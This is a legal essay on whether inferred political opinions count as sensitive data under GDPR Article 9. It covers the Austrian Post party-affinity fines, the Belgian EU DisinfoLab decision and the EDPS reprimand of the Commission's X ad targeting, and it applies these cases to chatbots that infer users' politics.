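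If the provider saves the note "leans conservative" in Lena's profile, Article 9 clearly applies, because the note explicitly describes an identifiable person's political opinion. It applies even though the note is probably wrong about her and the model wrote it without instructions. Austrian courts took a similar view of party affinities that Austrian Post had calculated from statistics. It is less clear whether Article 9 covers a note such as "values tradition", or a list of numbers like X's user profiles, which reflect people's politics without a label. On the Court's reasoning, such numbers probably qualify, but it has not yet decided a case about them.

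### The objection that everything becomes sensitive

Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* described OT as a very broad interpretation likely to affect organisations significantly. After the 2024 rulings, *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law*, an academic commentary on Lindenapotheke, asked what limits, if any, the notion of sensitive data still has.

One objection is that several of the Court's holdings, taken together, cover too much. If an uncertain or even mistaken deduction is enough, whatever the company intended, almost any record about a person could count as special-category data. A surname hints at ethnic origin, a regular order of halal meat at religion, and a postcode at voting behaviour. Online grocers, map services and libraries would all be processing such data about nearly everyone.

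In practice, a grocer would need explicit consent to deliver food, because legitimate interests and contracts don't lift the ban. Customers would click through one more form without reading it, and the forms that mattered, such as consent to a political profile, would look like all the others. If most businesses were in breach, authorities would also have to choose whom to pursue with little guidance from the law.

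Language models make this worse because a test based on what someone could deduce depends on who is deducing. A current model may infer a good deal from an archive of recipes and travel questions that revealed very little to a human reader in 2015. The archive could therefore become special-category data even if its contents stay the same.

The CJEU pointed out in Lindenapotheke that classifying data as sensitive doesn't forbid their use, since a pharmacy can rely on explicit consent or on the exception for health care. That helps pharmacies, but a grocer has no comparable exception for data about religion, and a chatbot provider has none for data about political opinions. datenrecht.ch also criticizes the Court's reasoning, calling its appeal to a high level of protection the all-purpose weapon of data protection law. The criticism has some force, because that aim alone would justify any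 extension of the ban.

### Certainty, purpose and context as possible limits

Some proposals would require a minimum degree of certainty before an inference counts as special-category data, an approach the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, once took. According to Fox Rothschild's *UK ICO provides guidance on processing sensitive information*, the ICO's guidance covered inferences that could be drawn with reasonable certainty, but not an "educated guess", even if it turned out to be right. A guess did count if an organisation processed the data in order to treat someone differently because of it. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO publishes new guidance on special category data* objected that nobody would know where an educated guess ends and reasonable certainty begins.

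A wrong guess about someone's politics can do as much damage as a correct one. A landlord who rejects a tenant for being a Green voter harms her whether or not she is one, which is presumably why the Court of Justice considers accuracy irrelevant. But the Court's statements about accuracy don't clearly cover inferences from weak evidence, since a conclusion can be false even when the evidence for it is strong. Suppose 10% of a town votes Green, and 13% of those who ask about cargo bikes do. Asking about cargo bikes is then slight evidence that someone votes Green, but it would be strange to say that the question reveals a political opinion. Some threshold seems unavoidable, and the Court will probably have to decide where it lies and whether it depends on what an ordinary reader or the best available model could infer.

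In April 2024 the ICO stopped focusing its guidance on how certain an inference is, according to its *What is special category data?*, though it maintains that its underlying policy hasn't changed. The purpose of the processing now matters more. Under the ICO's *Special category data*, an organisation that intentionally processes data to infer someone's political opinions must comply with Article 9, however confident it is in the result. But Lewis Silkin's *Special data in the HR context* (2024) quotes the regulator as saying that employers needn't treat every name or image as special-category data just because it might suggest ethnic origin.

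Paul Quinn and Gianclaudio Malgieri, in *The Difficulty of Defining Sensitive Data* (2021), also favour a test based mainly on purpose, with context as a fallback. A purpose test is easy to apply to the consultancy, which wants to know how people vote, and to the grocer, who doesn't. It would also keep most of Lena's conversation outside Article 9 until somebody set out to profile her.

The CJEU has twice rejected purpose as a condition, in Meta and in Lindenapotheke, so introducing this limit in the EU would require new legislation or a reversal by the Court. UK courts may take these judgments into account but needn't follow them, because they came after Brexit. A purpose test also fits language models badly. A model can infer a user's politics and adapt to them without anyone at the company asking for it, and a purpose test would give the company a reason not to check whether this happens.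 The ICO appears to be aware of this problem. Its January 2026 report on AI agents, *Tech futures agentic AI*, lists the unintended inference of special-category data among the new risks.

Context is a vaguer limit, and Szpunar's proposal for the pharmacy case relied partly on it. The same vegan order means little to a caterer but more to a campaign that has bought the caterer's customer list. Daniel Solove goes furthest in this direction, arguing in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) that inference has made lists of sensitive data unworkable and that the law should regulate according to the harm and risk of each use.

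The usual reply is that with a list, companies and users know in advance which data are off limits. Under a risk test, the company would assess its own risks first, and a user would find out much later whether a court agreed. Context can also change after the data are collected. A caterer can sell its records, and a provider can start showing advertisements next to chats it once used only to answer questions. I don't find this reply decisive, because the present list also gives little certainty if nobody can say which data belong on it.

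Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt's *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) proposes regulating the inference directly. Before drawing a high-risk inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the company needs the conclusion, and whether its method is statistically reliable. People could challenge the result afterwards. This would work well for the consultancy, which would have to defend both its wish to know how strangers vote and its error rate. It is less clear what a chatbot provider would have to justify if it didn't know that its model was drawing the inference. The proposal would also need legislation, and it would add duties without settling what Article 9 covers.

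### Political opinions in other countries' laws

The UK kept Article 9 in its own version of the GDPR. Political opinions or views also count as sensitive under Switzerland's Data Protection Act, Brazil's general data protection law, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act and Australia's Privacy Act.

California's privacy law lists ethnic origin, religious beliefs and union membership as sensitive information, but not political opinions. It does treat inferences as personal information if a business draws them to build a profile of a consumer. Consumers can limit the use of their sensitive information only if a business handles it to infer characteristics about them, which is close to the purpose test that the CJEU rejected. Virginia's list also omits political opinions. China's Personal Information Protection Law doesn't name them either, but its definition is open-ended and covers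 information whose leak could easily harm a person's dignity or safety. India's 2023 act has no special categories of data.

Japan protects information about a person's "creed", which covers thought as well as faith. But its regulator's guidelines exclude information that only lets someone guess a person's creed, and give buying or borrowing books about religion as an example. Under that rule, Lena's questions about cargo bikes and night trains would almost certainly not be sensitive, however much a model could deduce from them.

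## The Austrian Post case: party preferences calculated from statistics

Austrian Post has a licence to trade in addresses for direct marketing. From 2017 it calculated how likely people were to be interested in each political party's advertising, and attached the results to their names without asking them. The Austrian courts treated these results as special-category data, whereas Japan's guidelines would probably treat them as mere guesses. The dispute over Austrian Post's fine lasted until June 2026.

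### How Austrian Post calculated a party affinity

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *TE Vwgh Erkenntnis 2021/12/14 Ro 2021/04/0007* (2021), a judgment by Austria's highest administrative court, describes the method. Polling institutes asked anonymous respondents about their age, education, income, place of residence and interest in the parties' election advertising. Austrian Post used the answers to define marketing groups. It then calculated the probability that someone in each group would be interested in advertising from each of five parties, taking regional election results into account. Finally, it matched named people to these groups and copied the group's probabilities into each person's record.

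The resulting score, called a party affinity, had four possible values, from "very low" to "very high", and Austrian Post kept it with the person's name, address and date of birth. The court also mentions religious affiliation among the characteristics used in the calculation, so the company seems to have used one kind of special-category data to estimate another. Austrian Post sold scores to customers including political parties. According to GRC Report's *Austrian High Court Upholds €13 Million GDPR Fine Over Political Profiling*, about 2.2 million people had such scores.

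Suppose Eva Huber, an invented woman of 38, lives in the centre of Graz. Pollsters have interviewed 200 people aged 30 to 44 who live in city centres, and 70 of them, or 35%, were interested in advertising from Party A. Party A won 24% of the vote in Graz and 20% nationally, so the company multiplies 35% by 24/20 and gets 42%. If it calls everything above 40% "very high", Huber's record now shows a very high affinity for Party A, although she has never answered a survey. (The judgment doesn't give the real formula or cut-offs, so these are made up.)

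In this example, the label is wrong for 58% of the people who receive it. As with the consultancy's list of likely supporters, a campaign might still pay for the label if using it works better than sending leaflets at random.

### The ban and the fine

Austria's data protection authority opened an investigation on 8 January 2019, after press reports about the sale of political data. On 11 February it ordered Austrian Post to stop processing party affinity scores and to delete them. Austrian Post appealed to the Federal Administrative Court, which confirmed on 26 November 2020 that the company could not use the scores for address trading or direct marketing without people's consent (W258 2217446-1/35E). The court lifted the deletion order because the company had already deleted the scores, except those it needed for legal disputes. The Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof)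 dismissed a further appeal on 14 December 2021.

The fine went through separate proceedings, which took much longer.

| Date | Who decided | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Data protection authority | €18 million | Unlawful use of party affinities and other data |
| 26 November 2020 | Federal Administrative Court | Fine annulled | Formal error |
| After December 2023 | Verwaltungsgerichtshof (Ra 2020/04/0187) | Annulment overturned | New CJEU ruling on fining companies |
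| December 2024 | Federal Administrative Court (W258 2227269-1/39E) | €16 million | Mitigating circumstances |
| 24 June 2026 | Verwaltungsgerichtshof (Ro 2025/04/0007) | €13 million | Further points in the company's favour |

Post & Parcel's *Austrian Post fined €18 million for selling customer data* reported that the authority had also objected to Austrian Post's use of data on how often people received parcels and moved house. The company had the parcel data because it delivered the parcels, and it then used that data for marketing.

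The *Austrian Post* entry in Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, dates the annulment to 26 November 2020. The Federal Administrative Court therefore held that the scores were unlawful and cancelled the fine for them on the same day. The law firm CMS attributes the annulment to a formal error: the authority had not named an individual whose misconduct could be attributed to the company, although Austrian law required this at the time.

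The authority appealed, and the Verwaltungsgerichtshof waited for the CJEU to decide a similar question in a case involving the German property company Deutsche Wohnen. In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that an authority may fine a company without first identifying a responsible individual, though it must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof then sent the Austrian case back to the lower court.

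In December 2024 the Federal Administrative Court confirmed the main breaches. It lowered the fine to €16 million because of mitigating circumstances that arose during the long proceedings, according to GRC Report. 2B Advice's *Data protection violations in direct marketing*, a consultancy's summary of the ruling, adds that the court rejected the company's claim that its processing posed no high risk. Party affinities could help someone target people with political influence, and could harm those people if leaked.

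Austrian Post appealed again. The Constitutional Court declined to hear the case in December 2025, and in June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof set the fine at €13 million, plus €100,000 towards the costs of the proceedings. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *RS Vwgh 2026/6/24 Ro 2025/04/0007* (2026), an official headnote to this judgment, notes that Austrian Post had asked its data protection staff and the departments involved to check whether the scores were lawful. They wrongly concluded that the scores weren't personal data, and so never considered Article 9. The court still found the company grossly negligent, but counted the check somewhat in its favour.

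According to GRC Report, the court also treated several lesser breaches as part of the main one, but it rejected the company's argument that the fine should depend only on revenue from the unlawful activity. It used the whole group's revenue instead. The final fine comes to about €5.90 for each person scored.

### The defence that a score describes only a group

Austrian Post's main argument was that a party affinity contains no information about any particular person. The 42% figure in the example describes people aged 30 to 44 in city centres. Assigning Huber to that group may lead to a guess about her, but on this view the figure remains an anonymous average. The company compared its scores to published election analyses, which also let readers place someone they know in a group of voters. It argued that if its scores were personal data, publishing such analyses would be illegal too.

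This argument has some merit, because anyone who had the table of group averages and knew Huber's age and address could work out her score, so the score reveals no new fact about her. The data protection lawyer Rainer Knyrim defended a similar view in 2019, describing the scores as averages that the company merely ascribed to people.

An election analysis, however, doesn't list individuals such as Eva Huber. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof agreed that anonymous statistics are usually not personal data, but held that the company had gone further by attaching the results to named people. It relied on a distinction drawn by Austria's Supreme Court, the highest court for civil cases, between describing a group and marking an individual as a member of it. Car insurers similarly apply group statistics to individuals when they charge a 19-year-old driver more because of other young drivers' accidents.

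The courts also relied on *Nowak*, a 2017 CJEU ruling about an exam candidate who wanted to see his marked script. Under that ruling, information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. The Federal Administrative Court found that the party scores related to people in all three ways. Each score was a statement about a named person, its purpose was to avoid wasting advertising on uninterested people, and it could determine whether that person received a party's leaflets.

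Austrian Post also argued that, even if the scores were personal data, they did not "reveal" a political opinion, because the company had not collected them from the people concerned or derived them from their behaviour. It said any other reading would extend Article 9 further than the legislator had intended.

The Supreme Court had already rejected this argument in April 2021, in a lawsuit by one of the people scored (6 Ob 35/21x), and the Verwaltungsgerichtshof adopted its reasoning. Article 9 is meant to protect people from discrimination, including discrimination based on opinions that others only presume they hold. If an advertiser can pick out Huber because she seems close to Party A, so can someone who dislikes the party. The marketing context didn't reduce this risk, particularly since political parties were among the buyers.

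The company also objected that only certain scores would let anyone infer that a person liked or disliked a party. The court answered that rejecting a party, or being indifferent to all of them, is also a political attitude. A particular person's score therefore can't determine whether the data belong to a special category.

Both courts accepted a limit on what counts as special-category data. The Supreme Court agreed that data don't qualify just because someone could draw vague conclusions from them about a person's politics. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof considered it enough for data to qualify if an average, objective third party could recognise the person's political attitude from them. A record showing a very high affinity for one party and very low affinities for the other four clearly meets that standard.

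### Why a wrong guess is still protected

If Huber has always voted against Party A, her record is wrong, but it is still personal data, because the GDPR's definition covers opinions and estimates about a person as well as established facts. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof gave the example of the statement "X is a reliable employee", which is information about X even if it is false.

Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, which would be useless if inaccurate data weren't personal data. Excluding inaccurate data would also give companies an incentive to use poor methods. A firm whose scores were right 95% of the time would have to comply with Article 9 in nearly every case, while one that guessed at random could ignore it for most of the people on its list.

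Huber's record doesn't reveal any opinion she holds, so protecting it as data about political opinions extends the law further, to wrong guesses. The Austrian courts did this because a false label can do harm. In 2021 the judges considered the answer so obvious that they saw no need to ask the CJEU about it. The CJEU reached the same result in 2023, when it held in the Meta case that accuracy doesn't matter.

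### What people must show to get damages

Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for financial loss and for non-material damage such as distress. On 7 August 2019, according to datenrecht.ch, a regional court in Feldkirch awarded €800 to a man whose politics Austrian Post had estimated. The court thought that compensation required more than displeasure at a breach, because Austrian damages law requires harm to have a certain weight. An appeal court in Innsbruck reversed the award in February 2020.

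The most important damages claim came from a man known as UI, the claimant in the April 2021 Supreme Court case. Austrian Post had assigned him a high affinity for the right-wing FPÖ. It had not shared the score with anyone, but UI found it insulting and described great upset, a loss of confidence and a feeling of exposure. He asked for €1,000 and an order to stop the processing. The Austrian courts granted the order, but the lower courts refused the money, and the Supreme Court asked the CJEU what Article 82 requires.

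In *UI v Österreichische Post* (C-300/21), decided on 4 May 2023, the CJEU held that a claimant must show a breach of the GDPR, damage, and a causal link between the two. But national courts may not refuse compensation because the damage falls below some threshold of seriousness, as the Feldkirch court had assumed they could. National law determines the amount, as long as it doesn't make compensation practically impossible or excessively difficult to obtain. Compensation is meant to cover the damage in full, and Article 82 doesn't require the company to pay punitive damages.

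Huber would thus have to convince a court that the score caused her real distress, but she would not need to prove that she lost a job or became ill. The CJEU gave little guidance on how to tell such distress from annoyance at the breach itself. It also didn't consider whether party affinities are special-category data, because the Supreme Court had asked only about compensation.

A lot of money can depend on how strict courts are about proof. If all 2.2 million people had received €800 each, Austrian Post would have owed €1.76 billion, about 135 times the final fine. But most of them would probably never have sued, and many may not know they had a score.

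In a related case, *RW v Österreichische Post* (C-154/21), another man asked the company who had received his data, and it told him only what kinds of customers it had. The CJEU ruled in January 2023 that a company must name the actual recipients if asked, unless it can't identify them or the request is clearly unfounded or excessive.

### What carries over to a language model's guess

Suppose a chatbot provider saves the note "probably votes Green" in Lena's profile. It could argue, as Austrian Post did, that it has only applied a general pattern to her, one the model learned from other people's writing. That argument should fail for the same reason, because the note is attached to her account. The provider's position is somewhat weaker than Austrian Post's, since its guess is based on things Lena wrote herself, while Austrian Post's scores were not based on people's own political behaviour.

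The provider couldn't defend itself by saying it had never shared the note, because UI won his order over a score that Austrian Post had never shared outside the company. Replacing the note with "not interested in politics" wouldn't help either, because the Verwaltungsgerichtshof counted indifference as a political attitude.

Austrian Post's scores were entries in a database that any employee or customer could read and understand. The activations of a model processing Lena's questions may also contain information about her politics, but they needn't outlast the calculation, and nobody can interpret them without tools such as probes. An average third party would see only thousands of numbers. Under the Austrian standard, a provider can therefore reasonably argue that merely forming an inference doesn't reveal Lena's opinion, though the CJEU has not adopted that standard.

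The argument weakens once the inference changes an answer. Lena then gets different information because of a presumed opinion, much as Huber would get different leaflets. The Austrian courts regarded the scores as information about people partly because of this effect, but they did not have to decide whether the effect is enough when no label is stored.

The courts also left open how Article 9 applies to the data a company uses to calculate a score. The case concerned the finished scores, and the Supreme Court explicitly set aside the survey results and details such as people's addresses. It cited legal commentary on whether processing such harmless data is itself unlawful when the purpose is to estimate someone's politics, but didn't decide the question. The same question remains open for Lena's messages about cargo bikes and night trains, which are input data like Huber's age and address.

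In its internal check, Austrian Post wrongly decided that its scores weren't personal data and looked no further. A chatbot provider could face the same finding of gross negligence if it wrongly decided the same about its model's activations without examining what its memory feature stores or whether users' apparent politics change the answers they get.

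## Political opinions read from Twitter and X: decisions and advertising rules

EU DisinfoLab, a small Belgian association that investigates disinformation, used public tweets to sort French Twitter users by their politics, whereas Austrian Post never looked at anything people had written. Belgium's data protection authority fined EU DisinfoLab in 2022. In 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, reprimanded the European Commission for using words such as "Brexit" to choose the audience of an advertisement on X, formerly Twitter.

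### How EU DisinfoLab sorted French Twitter users

In July 2018 Le Monde identified Alexandre Benalla, an aide to President Macron, as the man beating a demonstrator in a video. A small number of accounts produced much of the resulting outcry on Twitter, and EU DisinfoLab wanted to know whether they belonged to activists or were spreading disinformation. Nicolas Vanderbiest, a university researcher who had co-founded EU DisinfoLab and volunteered there, collected the tweets with a commercial tool called Visibrain.

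*Décision quant au fond 13/2022* (2022), a ruling by Belgium's Autorité de protection des données, puts the number of users in the data at 55,000. The study sorted more than 3,300 of their accounts into four classes. One, named after the conservative party Les Républicains, contained nationalists close to the movement against same-sex marriage. Another centred on the far-right Rassemblement national, and a third on the left-wing La France insoumise, with some acknowledged false positives. The last mixed news media with Macron's party, so a reporter covering the affair could be classed with the president's supporters.

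The authority describes the classes as "communities" with porous borders, and EU DisinfoLab referred to a "cluster" file, so Vanderbiest probably grouped accounts by their connections to each other rather than by what their users wrote. The study also looked for accounts that seemed close to the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik, and one file labelled some of them "russophile".

Critics demanded the data before the study was published. On 5 August Vanderbiest tweeted a link to two files, one of which listed the classified Twitter accounts with their handles, display names and bios. EU DisinfoLab put its own files online on 7 August and published the study on 8 August. According to the study, only interested researchers and accredited journalists could get the raw data, but by then anyone could download them. More than 240 people complained, most of them to the CNIL, the French data protection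 authority.

### Accepted as journalism, refused as research

The GDPR requires anyone who collects personal data about someone from another source to inform that person. EU DisinfoLab gave five press interviews in early August but otherwise informed nobody, and it claimed the exceptions for research and journalism.

The authority agreed that EU DisinfoLab could in principle claim the research exception, which depends on safeguards for the people studied. For political profiling, it expected at least a record of the processing, a written risk assessment made in advance, and a public privacy policy explaining the method and how far the researchers had disguised people's identities. The association had none of these in August 2018.

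EU DisinfoLab had more success arguing that its work was journalism. The authority followed the CJEU's broad reading of journalism, which can cover a man who films inside a police station and puts the video online. Belgian law at the time didn't require a journalist to follow a code of ethics, though it does now. EU DisinfoLab was entitled not to inform the users because doing so could have compromised the study.

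The same study was therefore acceptable as journalism but not as research, because the authority expects researchers, but not journalists, to disclose their methods. The difference exists because journalists often have to protect sources, but it gives an organisation that profiles people an incentive to call its work journalism and explain as little as possible.

Neither the journalism exception nor the research exception covered the raw files. A journalist who publishes personal data has to weigh the public debate against each named person's interests, considering factors such as how well known they are and how they have behaved. The association could not have done this for thousands of people in a few days. The authority said the research exception would not have allowed the association to publish the files without disguising identities.

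EU DisinfoLab also relied on its legitimate interests in answering its critics and letting others check its sources. The authority accepted these aims but held that the association could have achieved them by disguising the handles and giving access on request. The association pointed out that Twitter told users in its terms that their posts were public and might be reused for research. The authority answered that Twitter also urged users in those terms to think carefully before posting sensitive information, and that people tweeting about Benalla could not have foreseen someone labelling them "russophile". It also rejected the argument that Twitter handles are already pseudonyms, because some were people's full names and the association had never checked how easily others could be traced.

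### What the fines were for

The authority found that EU DisinfoLab had made no risk assessment for the study, had secured its data poorly and had failed to report Vanderbiest's release of the files as a data breach. It also found that both defendants had published the files without a legal basis, had released more data than necessary, had not informed the people concerned and had breached Article 9. It dropped its objections to the missing processing record and contracts with data suppliers because the GDPR had applied for only two months.

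The Belgian authority fined EU DisinfoLab €2,700 and Vanderbiest €1,200, and reprimanded both. Together, the fines come to about seven cents per Twitter user, compared with €5.90 per person in the Austrian Post case. The authority had originally proposed no fine, but the CNIL objected. Both defendants had apologised publicly, and a bailiff had supervised the destruction of the data. The authority held it against EU DisinfoLab that the organisation had given inspectors undated compliance documents, which it later admitted had not existed at the time of the study.

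The decision clearly supports the principle that public posts can't be used for just any purpose. The authority said so several times, and Twitter's terms didn't change its view. But it never held that sorting the 3,300 accounts was illegal. It called the sorting political profiling that generated sensitive data, so it concluded that EU DisinfoLab needed better safeguards and documentation. It didn't consider which exception in Article 9 might cover the four classes.

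The Article 9 breach that the authority did find concerned the bios, in which some users had disclosed their own politics, religion or sexual orientation. Of all the data in the case, these disclosures most plausibly count as "manifestly made public", but EU DisinfoLab did not argue the point, so the authority did not need to examine that exception. Because the breach concerned what users had written about themselves, the decision settles little about what others may infer from their posts.

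A consultancy that profiles 50,000 people in one town couldn't claim the journalism exception, because it isn't informing the public about anything. That exception excused EU DisinfoLab from telling people it was using their data. The consultancy would also have to carry out a risk assessment, which the authority requires even of journalists.

### The Commission's campaign and the word "Brexit"

In 2023, the European Commission's department for migration and home affairs ran ads on X in the Netherlands promoting a proposed EU law against child sexual abuse material. Opponents call the proposal "chat control" because it could lead to private messages being scanned.

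X lets advertisers target users by keywords, such as words those users have searched for, or by "follower look-alikes", people who resemble the followers of a chosen account. Advertisers can also use keywords to exclude people. In its November 2023 complaint to the EDPS, noyb objected that the Commission had excluded people interested in terms such as "brexit", "Marine Le Pen", "Giorgia Meloni" and "Vox", the name of a Spanish far-right party.

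The EDPS applies a separate regulation for EU institutions, whose rules on special-category data closely match Article 9. According to the timeline in noyb's *C073-01 European Commission*, the EDPS reached a preliminary view against the Commission in October 2024 and confirmed on 13 December that the processing had no legal basis. It also held that the Commission was a controller and fully liable for the targeting, even though X matched the words to users. The EDPS reprimanded the Commission. It can fine an EU institution only for disobeying an order. noyb lists the case as "Partly Won".

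noyb argues that the only reason to exclude "brexit" from such a campaign is to remove people who sympathise with Brexit. The keyword is a crude way of doing so. A Dutch exporter who spent years complaining about Brexit on X might have been excluded along with its supporters, since the word shows what people pay attention to and not which side they are on. The Commission could also have had another motive, such as keeping its advertisement out of heated arguments.

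Under the CJEU's test, however, neither the motive nor such mistakes matter if someone could deduce an opinion from the data. An interest in Marine Le Pen probably meets that test. An interest in night trains is much less likely to, and the EDPS case doesn't change that, because the Commission used the names of politicians, parties and a referendum cause as proxies. The list of keywords also made the case easier to prove, and a regulator would find no such list at a chatbot provider whose model infers users' politics without being asked to.

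The EDPS case goes further on inference than the Belgian one. The EDPS treated the Commission's choice of audience as processing of political data, even though the Commission labelled nobody. EU DisinfoLab did give people explicit political labels, but the Belgian authority based its Article 9 finding on other data.

### Advertising on online platforms

Three newer EU laws contain bans on particular uses of political inferences, in addition to Article 9.

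| Rule | Whom it binds | What it forbids | Is explicit consent enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 9 | Controllers | Processing special-category data | Yes |
| Digital Services Act, Article 26(3) | Online platforms | Showing advertisements based on profiling with such data | No |
| Political advertising regulation, Article 18 | Controllers of data used for targeting | Targeting online political advertisements through such profiling | No |
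| AI Act, Article 5(1)(g) | Those who sell or use AI systems | Inferring individuals' political opinions from biometric data | No |

Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's regulation of online services, has bound X since August 2023. It bars platforms from using political profiles to target advertisements for any product, including non-political ones such as shoes. This duty falls on the platform, whereas in the EDPS case the advertiser was held responsible for the targeting.

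The ban in Article 26(3) of the DSA doesn't apply to small companies, or to the order in which a platform shows ordinary posts. It covers only online platforms, which the DSA defines as services that store their users' content and distribute it to the public. A chatbot that shows advertisements beside a private conversation doesn't obviously do that, so Lena's provider might fall outside the ban.

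Article 26(3) refers back to the special categories in the GDPR, so it is also unclear how it applies to proxies. Facebook removed options for targeting people by inferred political leaning, but major campaigns in the 2022 US midterm elections got around the change by choosing innocuous-looking criteria that closely followed political and racial divides. Whether Article 26(3) would prohibit this depends on when such criteria "reveal" a political opinion.

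### The complaints against X

On 14 July 2025, nine organisations complained that X was breaking this rule. Their evidence came from the research group AI Forensics, which searched the public repository of advertisements that the DSA requires X to keep. According to Techwalla's *X Ads Sensitive Personal Data Targeting*, the data covered September 2023 to May 2025, and researchers checked the advertisers' targeting choices by hand.

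The groups' joint statement, CDT Europe's *Suspected Violations by 𝕏 of Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act* (2025), gives examples of advertisers targeting or excluding users based on keywords they had engaged with. The oil company TotalEnergies excluded users who had engaged with keywords related to green politicians, and McDonald's excluded those who had engaged with keywords related to its own trade union. The fashion retailer Shein targeted users who had engaged with keywords about French politics. Brussels Signal, a media company with ties to right-wing parties, targeted those who had engaged with the names of far-right parties and politicians.

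Some of these examples are stronger than others. Someone who follows French politics may hold any opinion, so Shein's keywords reveal little. Brussels Signal's choice is much more specific, and it was most plausibly looking for sympathisers. TotalEnergies did almost exactly what the Commission had done, but with the opposite political camp. X could argue that matching a keyword isn't profiling because it doesn't evaluate anyone. That defence would be harder to make for follower look-alikes, where X itself has to calculate who resembles a politician's followers.

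X's own policy supports the complainants' case. X's *Targeting of Sensitive Categories* prohibits advertisers from using keywords to target people by sensitive categories, and those who do risk removal. X might blame its advertisers for breaking this policy, but the DSA applies to the platform, and the keywords were in X's own repository.

That repository also exposes X to more scrutiny than its competitors face. Meta, for example, discloses only basic demographic criteria, according to AI Forensics' *When Personal Becomes Profitable* (2025). The lack of similar findings about other platforms is therefore weak evidence that they behave better.

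Reports differ on who received the complaint. CADE's *Civil society groups file DSA complaint against X* names the national coordinators for the DSA in France, Germany and the Netherlands, while Foo (2025), in *X hit by complaints to EU over user data and targeted advertising*, names the European Commission and the French media regulator. Both could be partly right, because the complainants asked both the coordinators and the Commission to investigate. National coordinators normally pass such complaints to the country where the platform has its European base, which for X is Ireland. X lost a court case against the Irish regulator in October 2026 over its handling of user complaints more generally, according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk's 'X' loses High Court challenge handling of complaints* (2026).

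The Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA in December 2025, partly for shortcomings in its advertising repository, but the decision didn't concern Article 26(3). In 2024, a similar complaint led LinkedIn to stop letting advertisers target people by their LinkedIn group membership.

Agence Europe's *European Commission’s targeted advertising campaign* reported that noyb filed a separate complaint against X with the Dutch data protection authority on 14 December 2023, alleging that X had unlawfully used people's political opinions and religious beliefs in the Commission's campaign. When the EDPS ruled against the Commission a year later, noyb noted that X might also be responsible, but reported no outcome for its complaint against the platform.

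### Political advertisements

Since October 2025, a stricter regulation has applied to political advertising. Under Article 18, an advertiser may use personal data to target an online political advertisement only if the controller collected the data from the person concerned, who explicitly consented to its use specifically for political advertising. Even then, the targeting may not involve profiling with special-category data. Parties can still send newsletters to their members and subscribers.

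If a party used the consultancy's list of likely voters to target online advertisements, it would meet none of Article 18's conditions. Article 18 wouldn't apply if the party used the list to decide which doors to knock on or where to send leaflets by post, the kind of advertising for which Austrian Post's scores were useful. Only the GDPR would restrict those uses.

The regulation's definition of political advertising includes messages designed to influence a legislative process, so the Commission's campaign for its own proposal would probably now qualify, though TotalEnergies' ordinary commercial advertisements would not. Google and Meta responded to the regulation by ending political advertising in the EU. This removes much of the targeting that the regulation was meant to limit, but also a cheap way for small parties to reach voters.

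### Why the AI Act's ban leaves out text

Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited the use of AI for biometric categorisation that sorts individuals to infer their political opinions, race, religious beliefs or certain other sensitive characteristics. Biometric data result from the technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or a voice. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a system that analyses the photos people upload to a social network, guesses their political orientation and sends them matching political messages.

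This ban would not apply if the same system read the captions instead of the faces. In discussing a related ban on emotion recognition, the guidelines count how a person types as biometric data, but not what they write. By the same distinction, this ban does not cover EU DisinfoLab's classification, the consultancy's list or GPT-4o's guesses about Reddit users.

One argument for treating faces more strictly is that people can choose their words but can't easily hide their face. The argument is weaker for political inferences, because Lena wasn't thinking about her politics when she chose her words. If she spoke to her chatbot instead of typing, the ban would cover a system that sorted users politically by their accents, but not one that sorted them by their interest in the night train to Stockholm.

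## Data protection law applied to chatbots, and the proposed changes

Since the AI Act's ban does not cover text, the GDPR remains the main limit on what a chatbot provider may infer from Lena's typed questions. Italy's data protection authority applied the GDPR to ChatGPT in 2023, but the case concerned a data leak, training and age checks rather than inferences about users. A court annulled the resulting fine in March 2026. The EU is now negotiating an amendment to Article 9 of the GDPR that is specific to AI.

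### Italy's case against OpenAI

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* recounts. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban on 11 April, after OpenAI offered to cooperate, and ordered several measures, including an information campaign in the Italian media.

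The investigation ended with Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), announced in December 2024, which fined OpenAI €15 million. The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), in its judgment on the fine, summarised the five charges: OpenAI had not reported the leak to the Garante, could not show that it had identified a legal basis for training its models before it started, had an inadequate privacy policy, had no system for checking users' ages, and had not properly run the information campaign ordered in 2023. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month campaign on radio, on television, in newspapers and online.

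None of the charges fell under Article 9 or concerned what ChatGPT infers about its users. The decision could hardly have covered ChatGPT's memory feature, because the Garante limited it to breaches completed before 15 February 2024, and OpenAI had only begun testing the feature that month.

The Rome court annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante no longer had the power to make it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that operates across the EU from a main office in one member state answers mainly to that state's authority, called the lead authority. OpenAI had no such office when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. OpenAI founded an Irish subsidiary four days after the leak, and on 15 February 2024 the Irish authority formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's European establishment. The Garante had brought its charges three weeks earlier.

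The Garante argued that it kept jurisdiction over breaches OpenAI had already completed, and it sent Ireland only the files on continuing ones. The court rejected this distinction, relying on a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the company sets up its main office before the final decision. The court reasoned that, under the Garante's distinction, an authority would have to examine whether a breach had ended before it could know whether it had jurisdiction over it.

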